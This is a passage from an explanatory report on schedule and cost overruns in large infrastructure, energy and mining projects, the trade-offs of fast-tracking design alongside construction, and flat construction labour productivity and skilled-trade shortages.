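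The means are well above the medians, even though they leave out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. The typical building took 5% longer than planned to open, but one in five took at least 68% longer. Costs also have a long tail. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, reports that 18% of IT projects overran their budgets by more than half, and that those projects overran by 447% on average.

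### Energy projects and mines

In 2014 Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher at Boston University, Nugent and Gilbert examined 401 power plants and transmission projects in 57 countries and found that the owners had underestimated the cost of three in four. Sovacool's 2025 study with Hanee Ryu covers 662 energy projects in 83 countries, built between 1936 and 2024. The average project took almost two years longer than planned and cost 40% more, according to Hurley, who described the study for the university.

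Lateness varied greatly by technology. In Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*, nuclear plants ran 64% late on average and geothermal plants 58.8%, while solar farms finished close to schedule. Vogtle 3 was much later than the nuclear average, taking almost three times as long as its 2006 schedule allowed. The nuclear figure is a mean, so a few very late reactors could account for much of it.

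Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, used a more exact baseline, the schedule at the final investment decision. They compared it with the date of commercial operation for 401 clean-energy projects completed between 1980 and 2023. On average, the projects took 1.51 times as long as planned, or 1.39 times without nuclear plants. Solar projects kept to schedule best, and plants that make hydrogen by electrolysis did worst. But Greig and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 renewable projects that found delays growing this century for every type and size, so solar's good record may not hold. Greig and colleagues' work is not independent of Flyvbjerg's, because three of the four researchers have worked for or run Oxford Global Projects.

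The consultancy McKinsey has collected figures on 80 mining projects. Their timelines ranged from under two years to eight years, evidently measured from long after discovery. McKinsey's *The capex crystal ball* reports an average delay of about 25%, but 54% of the projects were less than 10% late. A third of copper projects ran more than 30% late, compared with about an eighth of projects for other metals. Projects costing over $1 billion were 52% late on average.

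In an older McKinsey sample, a few projects accounted for most of the delay. The sample covered 41 mining projects of at least $500 million completed between 2008 and 2018, according to International Mining's *McKinsey presents 'mega project' blowouts and how to avoid them at PDAC* (2019). About a fifth cost more than double their budget, and these opened 29 months late on average. Another 44% overran their budgets by 15 to 100% and opened seven and a half months late. Assuming the rest finished on time, the worst fifth accounted for more than 60% of the total delay.

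The accounting firm EY used an earlier baseline, a project's first estimates. Its 2015 review covered 108 mining projects of more than $1 billion each, according to McGinn's *Project cost blowouts plaguing miners*. Engineering News' *More than two-thirds of megaprojects face cost overruns* reported that half were running late even after their owners had tried to speed them up. Some were evidently still under way, so the final share of late projects was probably higher.

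### What a late starting date leaves out

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, followed 25 roads through the government's approval stages and measured them from three starting dates. A road enters Category C when officials accept the idea, Category B when they set aside resources for it, and Category A when it is ready for bids from contractors.

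| Clock starts at | Mean delay | Median delay | 80% were no later than | Share that ran late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category C (idea accepted) | 58% | 26% | 75% | 8 in 10 |
| Category B (resources set aside) | 30% | 22% | 53% | 8 in 10 |
| Category A (ready for bids) | 18% | 8% | 26% | 9 in 10 |

Nearly every road was late whichever starting date was used, but the average delay was three times as large when measured from the first stage as from the last.

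Hong Kong's small sample is better evidence on this point than the British report, which seems to contradict it. The British median delays are the same at all three stages of a business case, and only the tail changes. But the figures for the earlier stages look like a standard adjustment, because the 80% figure is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the stage before the full business case for rail, roads, bridges and buildings alike. Real projects are unlikely to produce four identical increases.

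The choice of starting date matters even more for the plants and mines in the earlier sections. SunZia took more than three times as long from application to operation as its developers had hoped, but nearly all that delay disappears if it is measured from the financing in December 2023. Resolution is not in any dataset that starts at the investment decision, because its owners have not made that decision.

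Greig and colleagues acknowledge this "survival bias" in their data, which contain only projects that owners financed and finished. The record looks much worse when projects are counted from their announced opening dates. Only 29% of the carbon capture projects due to start in 2024 were operating by September 2025 (Anchondo, 2025, *Carbon capture projects often miss deadlines*). Analysts blamed permits and poor economics, which often stop a project before the investment decision.

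Greig and colleagues interviewed 20 senior energy executives, who said that the missing period, before the decision, usually takes about as long as construction and commissioning together. The executives came from Greig's own contacts, but in Hong Kong's records, too, more than half of the time on road projects passed before construction began.

### Which phase slips most

None of these studies publishes planned and actual dates for engineering, procurement, construction and commissioning, so nobody can use them to rank the four phases by delay.

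The Hong Kong figures allow a rough estimate of how much delay arose before and after a project was ready for bids (Category A). The roads took 8.9 years on average. If that was 58% longer than planned, the plan was about 5.6 years and the delay about 3.3. If the work after Category A took half of the 8.9 years and ran 18% late, it accounted for about 0.7 years of the delay, or roughly a fifth. The other four-fifths arose earlier. Using medians instead of means gives almost the same share.

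Some of that earlier delay is probably building time that engineers added to the plan as the design became clearer. Procurement and installation could well account for more of the delay in power plants than in roads, which need no turbines or reactor vessels. This is consistent with Forsyth and colleagues' model of an American reactor, in which equipment suppliers caused the largest share of the delay.

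McKinsey attributed about two-thirds of the delay in the mining projects it studied to poor initial assessments and one-third to poor execution. The first category combines two kinds of failure. If a company skips tests on its ore and then has to rebuild the processing plant, better front-end engineering would have let the mine open sooner. If the company promised to finish in three years when the work was always going to take four, a better assessment would have made the schedule accurate, but the mine would have opened no sooner.

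In figures on construction contracts from HKA, a consultancy that handles claims, contractors worldwide asked for extra time averaging 61.3% of the planned duration. That overstates normal delays, because HKA mostly sees projects in dispute and contractors may ask for more time than they need.

Mining and metals projects are also often delayed at start-up. In 1981 the consultancy Charles River Associates studied such projects for the World Bank and concluded that delays were the rule, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Delays bog projects*. The causes included a flooded shaft, a badly designed furnace and ore that varied more than expected. The furnace and ore problems began as gaps in the design or the drilling but caused delays later. Records that assign each lost month to the phase in which it occurred therefore understate the delay that began in design.

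An early delay can shrink if later tasks have spare time in their schedules, but it can also grow, as when a developer joins the turbine queue late or a survey team misses a season. Delays also accumulate where one task depends on many others. If installation needs ten deliveries, each with an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Very long delays can change the project itself. Sovacool and Ryu found that the relationship between delay and cost shifted once a project was 87.5% late, when owners began to redefine or restructure the work.

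### Four explanations

Flyvbjerg's main explanation is optimism. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who plan a task concentrate on its steps and neglect how long similar tasks have taken. Each step looks achievable, and the planner leaves out events such as floods and lawsuits, which delay some projects every year.

In *strategic understatement*, a promoter competing for money deliberately presents a short schedule and a low cost because honest figures might lose. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats optimism (the delusion) and understatement (the deception) as complementary. Better information would help an optimistic planner, but a promoter who understates on purpose already has it.

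*Poor front-end work* is the explanation most directly related to design. The Project Management Institute quotes Alexander Budzier, who runs Oxford Global Projects, as saying that most projects spend 3 to 5% of their cost on planning, while those that meet their budget, schedule and benefits spend 20 to 30%. But only about 110 projects (0.5% of 22,000) met all three, and owners who plan thoroughly may also run the rest of their projects better. The executives Greig and colleagues interviewed all expected that cutting front-end work short would make more projects late. They had seen developers cut it short to qualify for subsidies with a deadline, as Vogtle's owners may have done.

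When McKinsey asked mine owners and contractors what causes overruns, both groups ranked complexity first. Owners ranked inadequate design second, while contractors chose poor project management. Size is a rough proxy for complexity, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Sovacool and Ryu found that costs escalated much more in plants above 1,561 megawatts. But in Sovacool's 2014 data, larger size raised overruns only for hydroelectric dams, according to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*. Flyvbjerg emphasises repetition instead. In Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, he says that a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so crews can correct their mistakes as they go.

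The median building was only 5% late and the median IT project was on time, so most planners of those projects estimated reasonably well and a minority failed badly. General optimism among planners does not fit this pattern very well, because it would make the typical project late. It seems to fit rail better, where the median project was 20% late.

### The dispute with the critics

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's findings "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied point by point in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018). The dispute was about cost, but most of the issues also apply to time.

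Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure from the contract, which comes after the decision to build and so gives smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues accept that baseline for judging contractors, but they measure from the decision to build because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate figures. Critics also object that the original sample of 258 transport projects is not representative. Flyvbjerg acknowledged this in 2002, and argued that projects with usable records probably perform better than the rest.

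The sharpest disagreement is about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attribute overruns to scope changes and complexity. Flyvbjerg's side attributes them to bias, and points out that some planners have admitted to understating costs on purpose. It also argues that the errors run too consistently in one direction to be chance. That pattern rules out random error, but scope changes could also produce it, because they usually add work. A planner who doesn't allow for likely scope changes is also being optimistic, so the two sides may sometimes be describing the same mistake.

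Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, makes the more practical objection that outsiders cannot check Flyvbjerg's database. Chapman, also at Oxford, used public records on all 138 major English road schemes completed between 2001 and 2016. The median scheme cost 2.4% more than forecast, and 42% came in on or under budget. In Flyvbjerg's data on 202 British roads, by contrast, the median overrun was 18% and nine in ten roads went over budget.

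Contingency could explain much of the gap. The Oxford figures compare the final cost with an estimate that excludes any allowance for risk, while Chapman used the forecast at the final decision, which probably included one. A project that spends its allowance can therefore be on budget by Chapman's measure but over budget by Oxford's. There is no comparable test for lateness, because the British report has schedule data for only seven British roads, whose median delay was zero.

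### A forecast from past projects

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to start from the results of similar projects, a method now called *reference-class forecasting*. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The forecaster collects completed projects of the same kind, ranks their overruns and reads off the one that a chosen share of projects did not exceed:

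forecast duration = planned duration × (1 + overrun at the chosen percentile)

Suppose an owner decides in January 2027 to build a plant in 60 months, for opening in January 2032. This example uses rail figures because none of the studies of power plants or mines gives the full set of percentiles. The median rail project ran 20% late, which would give the plant an even chance of opening within 72 months, by January 2033. Four in five rail projects ran no more than 61% late, which would give it an 80% chance of opening within about 97 months, by January 2035.

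The choice of comparison matters, as the other two classes show.

| Past projects used | 50% chance of opening by | 80% chance of opening by |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | January 2033 | January 2035 |
| Roads | July 2032 | November 2034 |
| Buildings | April 2032 | May 2035 |

The 50% dates differ by nine months and the 80% dates by six months. The average delay of 39% that Greig and colleagues report for non-nuclear energy projects would put the opening in December 2033, between the two rail dates.

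The forecast should change as time passes. If the plant is not open by January 2032, the owner can drop past projects that finished on time from the comparison. About six in ten rail projects were late, so the median late project is near the 70th percentile of all rail projects, between 20% and 61% late. The owner should then expect another one to three years of work, even if the site team promises six months.

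Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the method on the costs of 18 Hong Kong roads, forecasting each road's cost from the others. The allowance meant to be enough for 50% of roads would have covered 9 of them, and the allowance meant for 80% would have covered 14. They used past data from a single agency and did not test schedules.

A manager given the 80% date may also use all the time available. The Hong Kong researchers suggest giving the project manager a small budget allowance and keeping the rest at a higher level, and an owner could divide the spare months the same way. They also warn against shortening a forecast without strong evidence that the project is better than its predecessors. An owner who expects new design software to save six months, for example, would need to show that earlier projects using it had opened sooner.

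## Overlapping design with construction

Fast-tracking means deliberately starting construction before the drawings are finished. It was already familiar by 1973, when Alcabes's *Fast-track scheduling* described how managers used it to build a health sciences centre at McMaster University in Ontario. It is now normal in industry. The Construction Industry Institute, a research body funded by owners and contractors, reports in *Successful Design in Fast Track Projects* (2007) that design and construction often overlap by more than 90%, and that crews may start when the design is 10% complete.

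Fast-tracking is a planned overlap of design and construction, whereas the overlap at Vogtle happened because the drawings were late. In both cases, crews build from information that may change.

### Concurrent engineering

Manufacturers call the same practice *concurrent engineering*. A carmaker's toolmakers, for example, start on the dies that will press a door while designers are still adjusting the door's shape.

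Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, studied overlapping development work at a German carmaker. One researcher spent four months on site following ten decisions about a new car's heating and cooling system. A car executive compared working from preliminary information to planning a kitchen from an architect's early floor plan, where a planner who starts too soon will probably have to do the job twice. The company's own planners expected the usual information, only six months earlier. Earlier research had found that rework from starting too soon can take up to half of a project's engineering capacity.

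Terwiesch and his colleagues distinguish between how precise a piece of information is and how likely it is to change. If a car's weight is given as 2,900 to 3,100 pounds and that range won't change, an engineer can safely design the brakes for 3,100 pounds. An exact figure of 3,126 pounds is less useful for this if it may rise next month.

Design changes cost more in construction than in car development. Until a carmaker cuts its dies, much of its rework is redrawing, but a construction crew may have to tear out poured concrete.

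### When overlap pays

The standard model comes from *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997), which applied it to pagers and car doors. The model uses two properties to describe a pair of tasks in which the later one needs information from the earlier one.

*Evolution* is how quickly the information approaches its final value. At the start, engineers may know only that a machine will weigh between 200 and 400 tonnes. Evolution is fast if they can narrow that range to between 290 and 310 tonnes within a few weeks, and slow if it stays wide until the last month.

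*Sensitivity* is how much of the later work a change would spoil. A foundation with spare strength can take a heavier machine without alteration, so its sensitivity is low. Pipes already cut to length have high sensitivity, because moving the machine by a few centimetres can make them useless.

| | Later work has low sensitivity | Later work has high sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Information settles early | Start the later work early and also fix the design early | Fix the design early, then start the later work |
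| Information settles late | Start from provisional figures and revise | Start only the parts whose information has settled |

Khoueiry, Srour and Yassine (2012), in *Assessment of Evolution and Sensitivity in Construction Projects*, applied these ideas to building sites. They point out that overlap is possible only when a task is waiting for information. A crew can start a foundation before engineers finish the drawings, but it cannot pour concrete before the moulds are in place. An engineer on a 26-storey tower in Lebanon told them that, after two-thirds of the time spent on the mechanical drawings, the information was only 30% mature, because nobody could fix the routes of the pipes and ducts until all the trades had agreed on them.

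For *Sensitivity of Construction Activities under Design Uncertainty* (2009), Blacud, Bogus and colleagues asked experienced builders what makes construction work sensitive to uncertainty in the design. The answers included how much crews or workshops transform the raw material, how long parts take to arrive, how modular the work is and how closely the finished components interact. By these criteria, earthmoving is usually safer to start early than process piping.

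### A 60-month example

Suppose that design takes 20 months and building takes 40, and that nothing else holds up the project. In sequence, the plant opens after 60 months. If crews start in month 12, it opens after 52 months plus any time lost to rework:

opening month = month building starts + 40 + months of rework

Eight months of rework would cancel the gain, and the owner would also have paid for the wasted work.

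The likely amount of rework depends on evolution and sensitivity. The table below compares the Lebanese drawings with a second, illustrative case from Khoueiry and colleagues, in which information is 80% mature halfway through the design. The figures are based on the assumptions that the design matures steadily between the known points and that the share of work crews get wrong each month equals the share of the design still unsettled.

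| How the design settles | Opening month if each month of wrong work costs two months | Opening month if it costs three months |
|---|---|---|
| Early (80% at the halfway point) | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| Late (30% after two-thirds of the time) | 58.6 | 61.9 |

Two months is enough to tear out and replace a month's work, and the third month allows for crews waiting for corrected drawings. If the design settles early, the owner keeps most of the eight months either way. If it settles late, the owner gains about a month and a half at best, and otherwise opens later than if the crews had waited.

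Faster design avoids the risk of overlapping design with construction. If engineers finish in two months instead of 20, the plant opens after 42 months with no overlap, and crews have every drawing from their first day. If engineers finish in 12 months, the plant opens after 52 months, the same as with fast-tracking, but without any rework.

How much time the two-month design saves depends on the schedule the owner would otherwise have used. It saves 18 months compared with the 60-month sequence, but only ten compared with a fast-tracked project that goes perfectly. Most large industrial projects already overlap design with construction, so ten months is often the fairer estimate, plus any time saved because the finished drawings prevent rework.

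A two-month design would also need all its inputs within two months. *Best Modern Practices for Design in Fast Track Projects* (Construction Industry Institute, 2007) lists six common problems in fast-track design, including slow or inaccurate information from suppliers.

### Results across many projects

There is little evidence on how much time overlapping design with construction saves. The most specific figure comes from the Construction Industry Institute's *Model Planning and Controlling System for EPC of Industrial Projects*, which covers projects that combine engineering, procurement and construction. Users of its method estimated that it saved about 15% of the time a sequential project would take, or nine months out of 60. The report says that "no official claims are made" for this figure.

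The method overlaps design with construction, but crews have complete drawings and materials for each piece of work before they start it. Planners work backwards from start-up to decide what crews should build first, and engineers finish the drawings in that order. Users reported needing as much as 30% less construction labour than with other ways of fast-tracking. If that is right, much of the benefit comes from not having crews work from unfinished drawings.

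Larger savings are possible. The institute's *Radical Reduction in Project Cycle Time* (2004) describes practices used by projects that cut their total time by 25% or more, including planning from start-up, early planning and close control of materials. But the study looked at successful projects, so it cannot show how often the same practices fail.

*Fast-tracking's impact on project change* (Ibbs, Lee and Li, 1998) examined 108 construction projects and found that heavily fast-tracked ones generally had no more design change than the others. That may be because owners chose to fast-track the projects whose designs were already the most settled. The same amount of change can also do more damage on a fast-tracked project, because crews may have already built the affected part.

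*Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (Terwiesch and Loch, 1999) found that across 140 electronics product development projects, overlapping activities shortened development more when teams could resolve uncertainty early.

Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that compares industrial projects for their owners, is much more critical of overlap. Projects that put schedule ahead of cost spend about 7% more, according to *State of Industrial Capital Projects in Texas*, a presentation by Kulkarni, an IPA director. On a $5 billion plant that is $350 million, so opening eight months earlier would have to be worth at least $44 million a month. But the 7% also covers overtime and express deliveries, so it overstates the cost of overlap alone.

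Kulkarni also reports that engineering routinely finishes late, in Texas and worldwide, so a planned overlap tends to grow. If the 20-month design in the example takes 24 months and crews still start in month 12, they work from unfinished drawings for 12 months instead of eight. Kulkarni advises planning for a later start on site, as the only sure way for engineers to catch up. IPA (2016) attributes much of the low productivity on building sites to late drawings and parts, which would make the crews look slow when the delay began in the design office.

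Merrow (2011), IPA's founder, goes further in *Industrial Megaprojects*, where he argues that schedule pressure ruins more projects costing over $1 billion than any other single factor. His main example is a group of deepwater oil projects for which the company's chief executive had promised investors a production date. A vice president hired an inexperienced contractor to deliver them in 70% of the usual time and at 70% of the usual cost. They overran by billions of dollars, and the largest was four years late. The case shows the danger of haste, but the contractor's inexperience and the low budget may have done as much harm as any overlap between design and construction. IPA also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells advice on thorough planning, and outsiders cannot check its database.

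### The Empire State Building and the Sydney Opera House

The Empire State Building in New York took about 15 months to build, from the start of excavation in January 1930 to its opening on 1 May 1931. Architects had begun the design only in the autumn of 1929. Engineers released the steel drawings in stages, so mills could make the lower columns while draughtsmen were still drawing the floors above.

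The design of the lower columns depended on the building's height and outline, which the architects fixed early. Most floors were much alike, so crews could repeat the same work dozens of times. The Depression had also made workers and materials easy to find, and the project needed nothing like a modern environmental review.

The Sydney Opera House shows the risk of starting construction before the design is settled. The state government wanted to start quickly, and crews began the base in March 1959, before engineers knew how to build the roof. The base was a particularly bad part to build first because the strength it needed depended on the roof's design. After years of redesign, the roof's curved shells were too heavy for some of the columns already in place, and crews had to rebuild those columns. The building opened in 1973, ten years after the original target, and cost A$102 million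 instead of the planned A$7 million. The early start caused only part of the delay and extra cost, since the architect also resigned in 1966 and the government changed what the halls were for.

### Repeated designs and frozen interfaces

The simplest way to settle information early is to use an existing design. *Innovative Project Strategies* (Klerian-Ramírez, 2019), another IPA presentation, reports that companies building standard offshore oil and gas facilities spent less time choosing the project's scope and building, and still had better-defined projects when they started. Two-thirds of these projects belonged to a series, and results were worse when the core team changed between projects.

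The benefit disappears quickly when an owner alters the design. A single change adds about 11% to the cost the first time it is used, and altering a dimension by as little as 5% has a measurable effect. An owner who wants a "standard" plant with a few improvements may therefore take on the cost and risk of a new design.

Companies bidding against others sometimes have to promise a price before they finish defining a project. Wertz (2022), in *Mitigating Risks of Early Commitment in New Energy Projects*, says that standard equipment typically makes up 60 to 80% of the cost in these bids. Standard designs can't settle ground conditions, permits or local access, so the team should investigate the site first. Wertz distinguishes this early commitment from fast-tracking, in which companies skip definition work altogether.

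When most of a design is new, engineers can still freeze its *interfaces*, the points where one part meets another. If they fix a machine's weight, the position of its bolts and the places where pipes enter, one crew can pour the foundation while other engineers keep working on the pipes. Building in extra space or strength has a similar effect, as with the shell of TSMC's second Phoenix factory. The owner pays for margin it may never use but avoids rework.

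### Early contractors and factory-built modules

Builders can often tell early which drawings they will need first and which details will be hard to build, but under a typical contract they see the drawings only when they bid. The Construction Industry Institute studied *flash tracking*, an extreme form of fast-tracking in which tasks within each phase also overlap. Its *Successful Delivery of Flash Track Projects* (2016) recommends bringing in specialist contractors at the start, before the owner orders the main equipment. The researchers used three rounds of expert opinion to choose 47 essential practices, then tried a readiness test on 13 projects to see whether it was useful. They did not check whether those projects finished sooner.

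Building modules in a factory lets fabrication overlap with work on the site. Construction can begin before crews can access the site, and bad weather matters much less. But Klerian-Ramírez warns that modules need more engineering early on, that late changes cost more and that the method suits new technology badly. Modules thus shorten construction but make it more sensitive to an unfinished design, which hurt Vogtle.

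In the 60-month example, suppose modules cut building from 40 months to 30, but fabrication can't start until the design is complete. The plant would open after 50 months, two months sooner than with perfect fast-tracking. With modules and a design that took two months instead of 20, it would open after 32 months.

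## Construction labour: flat productivity and scarce trades

Even with factory-built modules and a two-month design, the plant in the 60-month example would still need 30 months of construction. How long construction takes depends on how many hours of labour it requires and how many workers the contractor can find. By most measures, an American construction worker produces no more today than in 1970. The tradespeople that power plants and chip factories need most, especially electricians, are also hard to hire.

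### Output per worker since 1970

Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that output per worker in construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, a fall of roughly 1% a year. They measured output as the industry's value added (revenue minus spending on materials and other purchases), adjusted for inflation with the official construction price index, and counted workers as full-time equivalents. In the 1950s and much of the 1960s, output per worker had grown faster in construction than in the economy as a whole. Yeh (2025), in *Five Decades of Decline*, a Richmond Fed brief, puts the fall at more than 30% over the same 50 years, while productivity in the whole economy doubled.

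Other countries have a milder version of the problem. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries for which the OECD had data. Across all 29, it rose by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their economies overall. In Britain, construction productivity grew more slowly than the national average until recently, according to the Office for National Statistics (2021).

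### Prices and quality

The decline in American construction productivity depends almost entirely on which price index is used to adjust output for inflation. Construction prices and general prices both rose by about 2.4% a year until 1969. After 1970 construction prices rose by 5.5% a year and general prices by 3.4%, so relative to general prices, building cost about 2.7 times as much in 2020 as in 1970. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjusted construction output with the general index instead of the construction index, productivity grew nearly as fast as in the rest of the economy.

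They then looked for other possible causes of the rise in construction prices. Material prices had followed general inflation, wages had grown only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere, and profit margins had barely moved. The main remaining explanations are that builders needed more labour and materials for the same building, or that buildings improved in ways the index does not capture.

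Federal Reserve economists Garcia and Molloy tested the second explanation in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (2023). They priced houses with a fixed specification, down to the kitchen countertops, and found that the cost had risen about as fast as the official index. They estimated that better energy efficiency had added only about 0.2 points a year to the value of houses. Even if every house from the 1980s was of low quality and every house from the 2010s of high quality, the index would be off by about 0.6 points a year. A statistical correction for unrecorded features put the error at no more than 0.8 points. Since house prices affect only part of the index, Garcia and Molloy concluded that unmeasured quality improvements lower measured productivity growth across the industry by no more than 0.5 points a year.

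Goldman Sachs makes a larger correction, partly because official statistics have used house prices to adjust the value of other kinds of building. It still finds that productivity fell by 0.3% a year between 1990 and 2024, compared with 1.0% in the official figures. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (2026) also points to a real decline, attributing about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996, in the US and abroad, to falling productivity.

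### Counting houses and hours

Researchers can avoid price indices by counting physical output. Goolsbee and Syverson divided the number of new homes by the number of people building them. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, compared the hours needed to build a given area of house. Garcia and Molloy cite an older study that used contractors' estimating manuals. The last two rows below are official figures that ENR reported.

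| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| New single-family houses per worker | 1990–94 to 2016–20 | 2.63 to 2.35 |
| New flats per worker | 1990–94 to 2016–20 | 10.6 to 10.0 |
| Single-family floor area per worker | 1990 to 2020 | Up about 0.5% a year |
| Labour hours per 100 square feet of house | 1962 to today | 85 to about 86.5 |
| Labour productivity in 200 building tasks | 1976 to 1998 | Up 31% on average |
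| Official productivity, single-family houses | 1987 to 2016 | Up 1.1% a year |
| Official productivity, blocks of flats | 1987 to 2016 | Up 3.7% a year |

Houses have grown, so floor area is a fairer measure of homebuilding productivity than the number of houses. Even by that measure, productivity rose only a quarter as fast as in the whole economy. The gain in individual tasks is disputed, because Potter checked 40 tasks in similar manuals and found no improvement on average.

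The official figures are the most favourable, but they omit subcontractors' hours, so a builder who hands the wiring to another company appears more productive. The distortion may be worst for industrial buildings, the category closest to chip factories. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) shows productivity there rising 45.7% in 2023 and another 16% in 2024. In 2023 output rose by almost half while hours rose by 2.6%. Contractors can't have become that much faster in one year, so subcontractors probably did most of the extra work.

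### Why productivity stopped growing

The data do not support lack of capital as an explanation for flat productivity. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the value of construction firms' equipment and buildings has grown 7.8-fold since 1950, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy, and that capital per worker also grew slightly faster in construction. The ONS reports strong growth in investment per worker in Britain. But firms may have spent the money on more of the same machines. Goldman Sachs notes that bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers were all available by the 1950s. Machinery rose from 4% to 12% of construction costs between 1948 and 1968, then fell to 10% in the 1970s and stayed there.

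Other economists blame the small size of building firms. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2023), by D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, shows that the number of homes built per worker rose sharply after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. It is now close to its 1930s level, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*, while the number of cars per worker has risen from 4.8 a year in 1939 to about 25. Most builders are small, and small builders are less productive and have less reason to invest in new methods. Manufacturers spend at least ten times as large a share of revenue on research as builders do, according to a Cato Institute brief. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that home builders would be about 60% more productive if their sizes matched those of manufacturers. This assumes that half the link between size and productivity is causal.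 Some firms may be large because they were already productive.

Regulation could explain why the firms stayed small, since strict land-use rules discourage large developments. Garcia and Molloy estimated that productivity growth in house building from 1980 to 2019 ranged from about −4% to +1% a year across states. Across metropolitan areas, weak productivity growth was most strongly linked to slow permits and had no link to a city's initial size or density. Goldman Sachs estimates that tighter regulation since the 1960s has reduced productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, almost cancelling the 0.8 points that new technology added.

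These studies of firm size and regulation mostly concern housing, and a company that builds chip factories is already large. *Bespoke design* is an explanation that applies more directly to industrial plants. Potter argues that builders rarely repeat the same job, because sites differ in shape, soil and climate and the US has about 20,000 permitting jurisdictions. About 15 million cars are sold in the US each year, but builders complete only about a million houses and far fewer power plants. Prefabrication has saved less than its supporters hoped, partly because modules need extra structure to survive transport. Subcontractors also rely on sparse drawings and shared habits, so a new method requires more design work and training, and a mistake can be expensive. AI could make the extra design work cheaper but would leave the other two costs mostly unchanged. Variety alone can't explain the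 decline, though, because sites varied just as much in the 1950s, when productivity was rising.

### How scarce the trades are

Most figures for the shortage come from organisations with an interest in it. Associated Builders and Contractors (2026), a trade association, estimated that the industry would need to attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. Its model converts forecast construction spending into jobs, at about 3,450 for each extra $1 billion, so these are forecasts of demand, not counts of unfilled posts. The 2026 figure was the association's lowest since 2021, which ENR's *Construction's Labor 'Relief' Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* attributes to slowing construction. BuiltWorlds' *Industry at a Glance* cites official data showing 227,000 vacancies in October 2025, about 46,000 fewer than a year earlier.

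The shortage is worse in some trades than in the industry as a whole. Electrical work makes up 45 to 70% of the cost of building a data centre, according to the electricians' union, IBEW (Fortune, 2026). Five technology companies planned to spend a combined $700 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion the year before, and part of that pays for buildings. If a tenth of the extra $300 billion went into construction, the association's ratio of jobs to spending would imply about 100,000 more jobs. Many would be for the same electricians and pipefitters that chip factories and power plants need. Immigration enforcement has also reduced the supply of workers, according to Fortune (2026).

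The official vacancy figures do not separate the trades. Government projections for the decade to 2034 give roughly 80,000 openings a year for electricians, about 45,000 for welders and a similar number for plumbers and pipefitters combined. Most of these openings arise because workers retire or change occupation, so they show how many people the trades must recruit but are a poor measure of how many workers the trades lack now.

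An American electrician's or pipefitter's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. A welder can learn the basics in less than a year but takes much longer to make reliable welds in high-pressure or high-purity pipe. An apprentice who started when TSMC broke ground on its first Phoenix factory would have qualified at about the time it reached volume production, or later. Apprentices do useful work while they learn, but experienced workers have to supervise them. In the short run, a contractor therefore has to hire skilled workers away from other sites or bring them in from elsewhere, as TSMC did from Taiwan.

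### From hours to months

For a chip factory that needs 35 million hours of site labour, the middle of Exyte's range, the length of the job is:

months = total hours ÷ (average workforce × hours per worker per month)

Suppose the workforce peaks at 10,000 and works 50 hours a week, or about 217 hours a month, ignoring holidays. The number of workers rises steadily during the first quarter of the job and falls steadily during the last, so the average is 7,500. Together they work about 1.6 million hours a month and finish in 21.5 months.

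A contractor who can find only 80% of the workers needed might ask them to work longer hours, but tired people get less done in an hour. If workers are plentiful, the contractor might add crews, but they queue for the same lifts, block access to each other's work and leave each supervisor with more people to look after. The Mechanical Contractors Association of America, whose members use its figures to claim compensation for delays, puts the loss of productivity from crowding several trades into one space at 10% in minor cases, 20% in average ones and 30% in severe ones.

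| Peak workforce | Hours per week | Output lost per hour | Length of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | None | 21.5 months |
| 8,000 | 50 | None | 26.9 months |
| 8,000 | 60 | 10% | 24.9 months |
| 13,000 | 50 | 10% | 18.4 months |
| 13,000 | 50 | 20% | 20.7 months |
| 13,000 | 50 | 30% | 23.7 months |

A 20% shortage of workers makes the job 25% longer, because fewer people must work the same total hours. In this example, that adds 5.4 months, and a 60-hour week recovers only two of them. Adding 30% more people saves three months if crowding is mild and less than one month if it is average. If crowding is severe, the factory opens two months later than it would have with the smaller workforce, and the owner pays for 50 million hours of labour instead of 35 million.

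A shortage in one trade can delay the opening almost as much as a general labour shortage. If the last ten months on the critical path are electrical work and a fifth of the electricians are missing, that stage takes 12.5 months. This can happen even when the contractor has 95% of its total workforce, because workers in other trades cannot do the electrical work.

### What crews wait for

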